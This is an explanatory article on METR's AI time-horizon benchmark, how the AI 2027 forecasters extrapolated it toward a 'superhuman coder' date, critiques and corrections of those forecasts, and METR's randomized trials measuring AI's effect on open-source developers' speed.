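# METR's time horizons and developer trials as evidence on the superhuman coder

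## The superhuman coder and METR's measure of task length

A superhuman coder is a hypothetical AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. The term comes from AI 2027, a scenario of AI development that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. Under their accompanying timelines forecast, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies of the AI as it has human research engineers. The average copy must finish the coding tasks of AI research in a thirtieth of the time the company's best engineer needs. These tasks include writing the code for an experiment but not deciding which experiment to run.

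The milestone matters to forecasters because AIs that code well should let developers get more done, which should speed up AI research and so produce better AIs. Much of the evidence on how well AIs code and how much they help developers comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do. In March 2025 METR reported that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every seven months. That July it reported a randomized trial in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. The AI Futures Project relied heavily on the task-length result and, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs."

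### From tasks to a time horizon

A percentage score on a fixed set of problems stops being informative once models solve nearly all of them, and few tests are useful for both weak early models and strong recent ones. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured ability in human time instead. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model has a given chance of completing, usually 50% or 80%, as estimated from a fitted curve.

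METR began with 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person one to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Ninety-seven come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours, and seven from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems that each count as eight hours. In a typical one-hour task, the programmer writes a Python script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast. A program scores every answer, so each task has to be self-contained and have a clear standard of success.

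To get the human times, METR paid skilled professionals, called baseliners, to attempt the tasks while being timed. They had about five years of relevant experience on average. METR collected over 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours, and defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. Almost everyone succeeded on the very short tasks, but only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench were successful. METR's researchers had to estimate the length of 21 HCAST tasks.

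Each model then attempted each task about eight times, working inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and returns the results to it. METR marked every run a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, the pass mark is a level of human performance. Then, for each model, the team fitted a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

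Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time the task takes a human, and $h$ and $\beta$ are estimated by the fit. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, has a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. The function $\sigma(x)$ reaches 0.8 at $x = \ln 4$, and $\ln 60 - \ln 15$ is also $\ln 4$, so with natural logarithms $\beta$ is 1. The formula then simplifies to $p = h/(h+t)$, which gives a success rate of 60/90, or 67%, on half-hour tasks, 33% on two-hour tasks and 11% on eight-hour tasks. The model therefore completes some day-long tasks but fails one in five tasks that take a person 15 minutes.

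The 80% horizon is calculated from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, which is always $4^{1/\beta}$ times as long. As Thomas Kwa explains in his notes on limitations for METR (2026), improvement on very long tasks flattens a model's fitted curve, which can lower its 80% horizon even if the model has become no worse at anything. In the 2025 paper, the 50% horizons were four to six times as long as the 80% ones. By February 2026, the ratio had reached nearly 14 for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR put at 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%. The two published horizons are not enough to determine how much of that widening reflects real unreliability on hour-long work and how much comes from forcing a two-parameter curve onto the data.

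### Seven months, and then about four

METR fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date, and the slope of that line gives the doubling time. GPT-2, released in 2019, has a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, which METR added after the paper's first version, has one of 110 minutes. Across the whole period, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. Using 80% horizons instead gives 204 days.

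Even in these data, the pace seemed to pick up around 2024. The o3 reading lay well above the long-run line (p = 0.006), and time horizons doubled every 143 days among models from 2024 alone. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025 and 185 for 2024, against about 210 historically. The two figures for 2024 differ by six weeks, as one should expect from slopes based on a handful of models. Still, other measures moved the same way. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* describes a clear speedup in several metrics that seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It also cautions that the tasks have answers a computer can check. Those are the easiest tasks to train on, and other kinds of work may not have sped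 up as much.

In January 2026 METR replaced its original collection of tasks, TH1, with a larger one, TH1.1. It added 73 tasks, dropped 15, revised 53 and moved its tests to a new software platform.

| | TH1 (March 2025) | TH1.1 (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, timed with humans | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
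| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure did not change, partly because METR never re-tested the models from before 2023 and kept their old estimates. The recent trend became steeper because its early estimates fell and its later ones rose. The estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, to about three and a half minutes each, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, to 214 minutes. The new platform had little effect, since three models that METR ran on the new tasks under both platforms got nearly the same results. METR's explanation is that the added tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

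TH1.1 soon became unreliable for the best models. A logistic curve can locate a model's 50% point only if the collection includes enough tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 few were left. Small choices in the analysis began to matter. Alexander Barry's note for METR (2026) reports that correcting one modeling mistake in March cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and barely changed those of older ones. On May 8, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its running page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

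The replacement, TH2, came out on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months on TH2's new and harder tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Those figures cover tasks with checkable answers; METR also tried tasks that call for judgment, where models do less well. The new doubling time is about 110 days, between the two recent TH1.1 figures, so TH2 supports the faster pace without showing a further acceleration. Over the 21 months from February 2025 to November 2026, the original trend of doubling every seven months would multiply a horizon by eight, while doubling every 3.6 months would multiply it by more than 50.

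### Where the numbers are weak

METR's estimates for single models are very uncertain. When Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late 2025, METR put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One participant in the discussion of *How to game the METR plot* said the range showed there was too little data for any reliable conclusion. TH1.1 narrowed the interval to between about three and twelve hours, which is still a fourfold range.

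The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates behind it, because all the models face the same tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon rises. Errors in the human times can also shift all the horizons together. If every task takes people twice as long as METR recorded, every horizon doubles, which moves the line on the logarithmic chart up by a constant without changing its slope.

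A reanalysis from November 29, 2026 supports this. METR treats the human time for each task as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) instead accounts for the uncertainty from failed human attempts that METR discards, averages based on only a few people, and guessed times for tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed more. Counting the failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, since people who give up on a task would presumably have needed longer than those who finished. A systematic timing error as large as the usual spread between baseliners would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, which TH1.1 puts at 320 minutes, could then be anywhere from a little over two hours to a little over twelve.

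An error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task could change the slope, and Kwa and colleagues found a likely case. They repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes from open-source projects for which annotators had estimated the human time. The growth was again exponential, but the doubling time was about 70 days, half that on their own tasks over the same period. They suggest that the annotators were picturing a maintainer who knows the code, and so underestimated how long an outsider would need, especially on the easier tasks.

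METR's long tasks are vulnerable to the same problem. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in TH1.1 have usable times from people who completed them, and the other 26 have estimated times. Faisal notes that most of the human times in TH2 are also estimates. If the estimators tend to guess high for long projects, the newest models look better than they are and the trend looks too steep. The bias could also run the other way if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest baseliners, whose quick times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional. The November reanalysis mentions this possibility but could not test it without more data from METR.

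The choice of tasks also matters more than noise in the timings. Moving from TH1 to TH1.1 shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, even though most of the tasks stayed the same. That change is more than twice the largest one in the reanalysis.

Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, raise a different problem, which concerns METR's scale more than its measurements. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted this relationship with one flexible curve for all 26 AIs, and got better predictions on held-out data. Their curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour is, on average, hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes a few minutes.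 Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Models crossed that flat stretch roughly between 2023 and early 2025, which may explain some of the apparent speedup in 2024. It cannot explain the growth that followed. On TH1.1, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 3.7 months, all within the range where difficulty does rise with length. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth either. They point out that the method fits the horizons without using release dates, so it does not build in the trend.

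The trend also doesn't depend on the logistic shape. A reply in the discussion of *How to game the METR plot* points out that many other curves fit the success rates about as well and lead to the same exponential growth. The data are less clear about the shape of the growth itself. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four different growth curves to the TH1.1 results and finds that they describe the past almost equally well but diverge afterwards, so any forecast date depends a good deal on the choice of curve.

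### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model can work unattended. According to METR, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Completing many short tasks does not amount to a long horizon, because a thousand one-hour math problems are still one-hour tasks.

The 50% is also easy to misread as the chance of success on each task. GPT-5's horizon on the original tasks was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where trying again helps.

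The humans in the comparison are also new to the task. Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix issues in METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. The AI agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times but were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times. For this kind of work, a one-hour horizon corresponds to between 3 and 12 minutes of a maintainer's time.

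A time horizon also doesn't measure the share of a job that an AI can do. Most jobs include work that no program can score and that depends on other people. When METR rated its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness," such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task, models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, though they improved at a similar rate on both groups. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use and found similar exponential trends, though the horizons themselves differed greatly in length.

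AI models' time horizons may be much shorter on work inside AI companies than on METR's test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use of AI with horizons on METR's scale. At 80% success, the METR-scale horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are uncertain because Naam projected the METR-scale horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks, and METR did not measure them. But a gap that wide would mean that the best models have horizons of minutes on the work that a superhuman coder would have to take over.

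Even a very long time horizon would establish only part of that milestone. The AI Futures Project's definition compares the AI with a company's best engineer, who knows the code, while METR's baseliners are competent professionals seeing the task for the first time. The definition also requires 30 times the speed and sets a limit on cost, but the calculation of a time horizon includes neither the AI's speed nor its cost.

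## How AI 2027 turned the trend into a forecast date

In the AI 2027 scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, uses two models to estimate when it would arrive in reality. Eli Lifland is one of the scenario's five authors, and Nikola Jurkovic worked at METR. The simpler model, called time-horizon extension, carries METR's trend forward until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder, then adjusts the date for things METR didn't measure. Most of the inputs are ranges. The program draws a value from each range, calculates an arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times. The median is the date by which half of the runs have reached the milestone.

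### Extending the trend

| Input (80% interval in brackets) | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 80% horizon needed | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Doubling time in March 2025 | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance that doublings speed up / stay level / slow down | 45% / 45% / 10% | 40% / 50% / 10% |
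| Added for cost and speed | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Subtracted for unreleased models | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |
| Median arrival | August 2027 | 2027 |

Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon. They used 80% because it seemed roughly the reliability a superhuman coder would need, and because METR already reported horizons at that level. All horizons are in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours.

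The two forecasters disagreed by a factor of about 80 on the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland thought an AI that reliably finishes real projects that take six months could automate large coding efforts. He raised six months to ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks are tidier than real projects and its baseliners are weaker than the best engineers. Jurkovic pointed out that the baseliners themselves have a horizon of only about 90 minutes, so an AI might beat people at many coding tasks long before its own horizon reached years. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* weakens this argument by explaining that the human figure is low because people tended to give up on long tasks, which probably reflects their motivation more than their ability.

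The forecasters considered three estimates of the doubling time: METR's seven months for 2019 to 2025, 3.5 months since 2024, and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified. They settled on 4.5 months, so their forecast assumes faster growth than the seven-month trend.

The forecasters also included runs in which growth is superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. One reason to expect this was the apparent speedup in 2024, though they noted that it rested on few data points. The other was that long projects seem to differ less from one another than short ones do. An engineer who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills for a two-month one, since planning and noticing mistakes are much the same in both.

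To be a superhuman coder, an AI with a long enough horizon must also be fast and cheap enough to run in large numbers. Lifland expected that getting there from human speed and cost would take about seven months. The forecasters cut that to four months because the AIs in METR's tests were already about five times as fast as people and at least five times cheaper on average. They then subtracted about five weeks because companies have better models internally than the ones METR can test.

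Finally, AI speeds up its own development in the model. The distance to the milestone is measured in months of progress at the 2024 pace, and as AIs become more useful to researchers, each calendar month covers more of that distance. The speedup applies only to better algorithms, which the model counts as half of all progress; the other half is growth in computing power. Lifland assumed that algorithms would improve 8.5 times as fast once superhuman coders existed, and Jurkovic 5.5 times, up from about 1.1 times in early 2025. Because of this feedback, later doublings take fewer calendar months even in the runs where the doubling time is constant when measured at the 2024 pace.

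### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put significantly more weight on the second model. It starts from the date when AIs match the best humans on RE-Bench's research problems and adds the time needed to close seven gaps between that level and real work at an AI company. Lifland estimated that the largest gap, raising the time horizon to about a month, would take 18 months of progress at the 2024 pace. The others were cost and speed (6.9 months), working without ready-made feedback (6), unknown difficulties (5.5), large codebases (3), specialized skills (1.7) and handling several projects at once (1.4). These estimates are mostly the forecasters' own judgments. Two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch together put feedback at 18 months and large codebases at 11. The model's median dates for the superhuman coder were December 2028 for Lifland, October 2027 for Jurkovic and January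 2032 for FutureSearch. Allowing for factors outside both models changed the three forecasts to 2030, 2028 and 2033.

### Why the shape of the curve matters so much

A simpler calculation, without the adjustments, shows which inputs matter most. Going from 15 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes about 9.4 doublings. If the first doubling takes $t_1$ months and each later one takes $d$ times as long as the one before, $n$ doublings take

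$$T(n) = t_1\,\frac{1-d^{\,n}}{1-d}$$

months. With $t_1 = 4$ and $d = 0.9$, that gives 25 months, or April 2027. A constant four months per doubling gives 38 months, or May 2028, and METR's seven months gives 66, or September 2030. As $n$ grows, $d^{\,n}$ shrinks toward zero and $T$ approaches $t_1/(1-d)$, which here is 40 months. On this curve, then, the horizon becomes infinite in July 2028.

| | 15 minutes to 1 month | 15 minutes to 10 years | 15 nanoseconds to 1 month |
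|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 66 months | 114 months | 316 months |
| Doubling every 4 months | 38 months | 65 months | 181 months |
| First doubling 4 months, each later one 10% shorter | 25 months | 33 months | just under 40 months |

On the accelerating curve, the required horizon has little effect on the forecast date. Requiring Lifland's ten years instead of one month delays the milestone by eight months, compared with 27 months if the doubling time stays at four months and four years if it stays at seven. This helps explain how two people whose requirements differed 80-fold could both arrive at 2027.

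The last column comes from an objection by titotal, a blogger and computational physicist who published a long critique of the models in June 2025. An AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon can do nothing, yet on the accelerating curve it reaches a one-month horizon only 15 months later than Claude 3.7 Sonnet would. The date of the infinite horizon depends only on the first doubling time and the rate at which doublings shorten. Nobody had measured that rate, which the forecasters set at 10%.

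*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025) argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how hard it is to double the horizon depends on how capable the AIs are. A much weaker AI belongs much earlier on the same curve, where doublings are slower. This fairly answers the nanosecond case, since nobody would start such an AI with a four-month doubling time. But the required horizon still matters no more than it did before, and the date still depends heavily on how fast the doublings shorten, a rate that comes mostly from intuition.

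titotal also ran the model backward to see whether it could reproduce the past. It fit poorly, especially in the accelerating case, and it implied that AI help had once made research slower than having no AI at all. The authors traced much of this to a bug in how the program increased AI's contribution to research. Halfway to the superhuman coder, Lifland's version had AI speeding up algorithmic progress 3.06 times, when Lifland had intended 1.87. With the bug fixed, the accelerating curve matched past horizons much better and the constant one worse. The authors said they got lucky with the better match, since they hadn't tested the model against past data before publishing it.

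Fixing the bug made Lifland's median nine months later. Lifland had already made other corrections in May 2025, prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson. The largest, which accounted for diminishing returns to research effort, added 13 months. Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The authors paid titotal and Johnson $500 each, and described changes of this size as normal in such a young field.

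In their reply, the AI 2027 forecasters concede that their thinking had been underdeveloped and that the 2024 speedup is weak evidence, but argue that 45% was too low a probability for superexponential growth. If an AI eventually becomes better than people at coding tasks of every length, its time horizon on METR's scale will be infinite. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate always stays finite, so growth would have to speed up at some point.

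It is hard to know when the acceleration would begin to matter. Lifland's own guess is that it becomes substantial once horizons reach weeks or months, which suggests that the model's curve bends too early. METR's later data also suggest this. If each doubling had been 10% shorter than the last, six doublings would have cut the doubling time almost in half. The horizon doubled about six times between early 2025 and late 2026, but the doubling time stayed at a little over three and a half months. Epoch AI compared several curves on METR's horizons and other measures of capability to see which best predicted data held back from the fit. On three of its four measures, including the horizon, the best was a pair of straight lines, one for each period, which on a logarithmic chart means one steady rate of growth followed by a faster one. So far, the horizon seems to have shifted to a faster exponential,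 and the model's continuous acceleration remains a conjecture about horizons that no AI has reached.

### What METR's graph contributed

The AI 2027 team has said that the scenario's content was all but finished before METR's report came out, which suggests that the 2027 date did not come from METR's trend. Daniel Kokotajlo says the team picked 2027 because it was his median for human-level AI at the time, based on the expected gains from training AIs to act as agents and on a crude early version of the benchmarks-and-gaps model. Lifland likewise says in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the scenario's date matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, and that the median had slipped to 2028 by publication. The team considered moving the story back a year but decided that this would take a lot of work and change little.

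METR's graph shaped the published forecast. The first model could not exist without the starting horizon and the evidence on doubling times, most of which came from the graph. In the second model, closing the time-horizon gap accounts for about two fifths of the progress Lifland thought was still needed after RE-Bench. The graph therefore helped make 2027 look plausible, and the team says it would have rewritten the scenario if the models had ruled out that year.

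In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can be years apart when a forecast has a long tail. In Lifland's original time-horizon model, the most likely year was 2026, the median was August 2027, and the 80% interval ran to 2039.

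### From the superhuman coder to the automated coder

In December 2025 the project replaced both models with a single one. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when an automated coder will arrive. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Lifland considers this a slightly lower bar than the superhuman coder, but the new model still put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. Much of the delay came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated, so it reflected a changed assumption about feedback more than new results from METR. The forecast date still depended on the time horizon. The forecasters chose the horizon an automated coder would need, and the model estimated how much effective compute (training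 compute adjusted for better algorithms) it would take to reach that horizon.

The dates soon moved earlier again. On April 2, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. They had switched to METR's TH1.1 tasks and added new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four and, impressed by Opus 4.6, lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one.

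A rough calculation suggests the doubling time mattered more than the lower requirement. Starting from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 63 minutes, a three-year horizon is about 12.5 doublings away, or 69 months at the old rate. The faster rate alone reduces that to 50 months, and the lower requirement then reduces it to 44. The full model gives earlier dates because it includes acceleration and help from AI. At this stage the authors still called the time horizon "the best individual piece of evidence" for forecasting when AI would automate coding.

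In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace. By August, the estimate was 70% to 90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

By August the time horizon had lost its central role. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from it had "huge weaknesses," because it was unclear which horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and because people disagreed strongly about whether growth would be superexponential. Much the same problems had made the 2025 model so sensitive. The update still used the time horizon as one of three ways to date the milestone, along with AI companies' revenue and the speedup AI gives their own software engineers.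 It gave the most weight to the speedup, because it is easier to say what speedup would count as full automation.

In its simplest form, the speedup method tracks the gain over working without AI. Kokotajlo put the current speedup at 2x, a gain of one, and the speedup at full automation at 20x, a gain of 19. Getting from one to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, full automation would arrive in May 2028. The 2x estimate is based partly on surveys of Anthropic's employees, who may well overestimate how much AI helps them, and partly on METR's trials with developers.

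All three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found mildly encouraging. But the same people had chosen the inputs for all three, and they admitted they might have unconsciously favored their existing views. Their median dates also still differed by more than two years, with Kokotajlo at November 2027, Brendan Halstead at January 2029 and Lifland at January 2030.

In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest, put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at only 50%. Less than three months later, on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. This milestone is a higher bar than the automated coder. It requires AI researchers so capable that a company would rather rely entirely on them than employ the world's best human researchers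 without any AI.

The main reason was again a METR result, this time an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic rather than a time horizon. The estimate was far higher than the forecasters had expected. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November 2026. The forecasters tried several explanations for the miss without reaching a firm conclusion, and warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors.

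None of the simple methods in the November update extrapolates the time horizon. One projects AI's "research taste," its skill at choosing which experiments to run, and gives July or September 2027. Another uses what employees say about how much AI speeds up their work and gives mid-2028. A third uses the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated and gives late 2027. The forecasters also kept their August model but discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate for Anthropic. The time horizon could affect the update only through that model.

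## What METR's trials with software developers found

Time horizons measure what an AI can do alone. The AI Futures Project's newer forecasts depend more on how much AI speeds up engineers. The project estimated this partly from trials in which METR timed developers with and without AI tools. In the first trial, in early 2025, the tools made experienced developers slower.

### The 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, the projects were ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

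Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up any that would take more than two hours. After the developer forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, a simulated coin flip decided whether AI was allowed. The developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none, on 136 tasks, but could not use generative AI on the other 110. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens, reported their own working time and submitted the finished code for the project's usual review.

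Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or the number of changes, which AI can inflate without getting more done. Here the developers fixed the tasks before the coin flip, so METR could compare the time needed for the same kind of work. The team fitted a regression:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{AI}_i + \delta \log \widehat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

$T_i$ is the time task $i$ took, $\mathrm{AI}_i$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon_i$ is unexplained variation. $\widehat{T}_i$, the developer's forecast of the time without AI, is a proxy for the task's difficulty. The percentage change in time due to AI is $e^{\beta}-1$.

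Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, and the 19% estimate comes from a regression that corrects for that.

The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. It had actually increased their time by 19%. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning specialists 38%. Although the developers misjudged the average effect, they were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longest. They also had some sense of where AI would help, since there was no slowdown on the third of tasks for which they expected the largest savings.

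### Why the tools cost time

Because AI was optional, developers who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped using it. They probably kept using it because they were over-optimistic about how much it helped. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including this over-optimism.

Another is that the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to its code. In the screen recordings of tasks where they could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it.

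The other three causes concern the setting. The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers already knew how to do. AI could help on unfamiliar ones, and one developer thought it had saved three hours on a tool they had never used. Developers also said that AI did worse in large, complicated projects and lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why an odd-looking line has to stay so that older software keeps working. The evidence on these last two points comes mostly from interviews. The researchers warn that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about any single cause.

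The evidence was mixed for ten possible causes of the slowdown. Developers may have done more than a task required because AI made extra work easier. With AI, they wrote 47% more code for each hour a task was forecast to take, but that could be chance (p = 0.16), and those who reported expanding their tasks slowed down less than the rest. Some developers may also have chosen to work with AI because it took less effort, even if it was slower, since 69% kept using Cursor after the trial ended.

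The team found evidence against the remaining six, most of which were possible flaws in the experiment. Cheating was rare, with AI appearing in only 3 of 54 labeled recordings of tasks where the rules forbade it. Other checks gave similar slowdowns:

| Version of the analysis | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 19% |
| Only developers who used similar editors with and without AI | 24% |
| Only developers who completed all their tasks | 21% |
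| Length of screen recordings in place of reported time | 25% |
| Extreme assumptions about tasks that nobody had reviewed yet | 14% to 23% |
| Without 25 early tasks that used another method of randomization | 20% |

### Objections to the trial

Sixteen developers is a small sample. In *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, a talk about the trial, Becker (2025) agreed that a study of this size should change people's views only modestly. The confidence interval starts at a 2% slowdown, and it is somewhat wider under a method that also accounts for random variation in which developers took part. The evidence that the forecasts were wrong is stronger than the evidence of a slowdown, because even the favorable end of the interval is far from the forecast 24% saving.

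The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference. These results are evidence against many critics' suspicion that the developers slowed down because they lacked practice. METR originally reported a speedup of about 25% for the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience. A second developer then told the team that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. That developer had slowed down, and adding their tasks brought the estimated speedup for the experienced group to roughly zero, but two people are too few to show whether long practice helps.

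Hourly pay may have given developers little reason to hurry. The pay was the same with and without AI, so it would distort the comparison only if AI made dawdling easier. Developers were idle for a somewhat larger share of their time with AI, but Becker saw nothing in the recordings to suggest that pay was the reason.

The researchers accept the objection that the developers knew their code unusually well. They make no claim about most programmers, and they say their results are consistent with large speedups on new projects or unfamiliar code. But experts working on familiar code are a relevant comparison for the superhuman coder, because that milestone is defined by what a company's best engineer can do.

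One participant, the only active maintainer of a browser engine written in JavaScript, completed 19 tasks over about a month of weekends, nine of them with AI. The AI's tests didn't match the project's style, despite plenty of examples in neighboring folders. One batch of tests that the maintainer had expected to finish in an hour took 4 hours 20 minutes. The maintainer recalled that AI made repetitive work more engaging, but probably no faster. The maintainer doubted that inexperience with the tools explained much, because they were easy to learn. The maintainer had worked on one task at a time during the trial, and expected bigger gains from running several AI agents at once.

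### The follow-up that lost its heaviest AI users

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, some from smaller and younger projects. Together they submitted more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals are consistent with AI having no effect on task time.

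METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. By late 2025 many developers used agents that could carry out whole tasks, and a growing number refused to do half their work without them, so some wouldn't join the trial. Among those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

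This selection effect can be large even when few tasks are missing. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI saves 20% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. AI saves 34% of the time overall, but if the developer keeps those two tasks out of the trial, METR measures 20%.

Other problems arose after developers had submitted their tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. The time spent on a task was also hard to record, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

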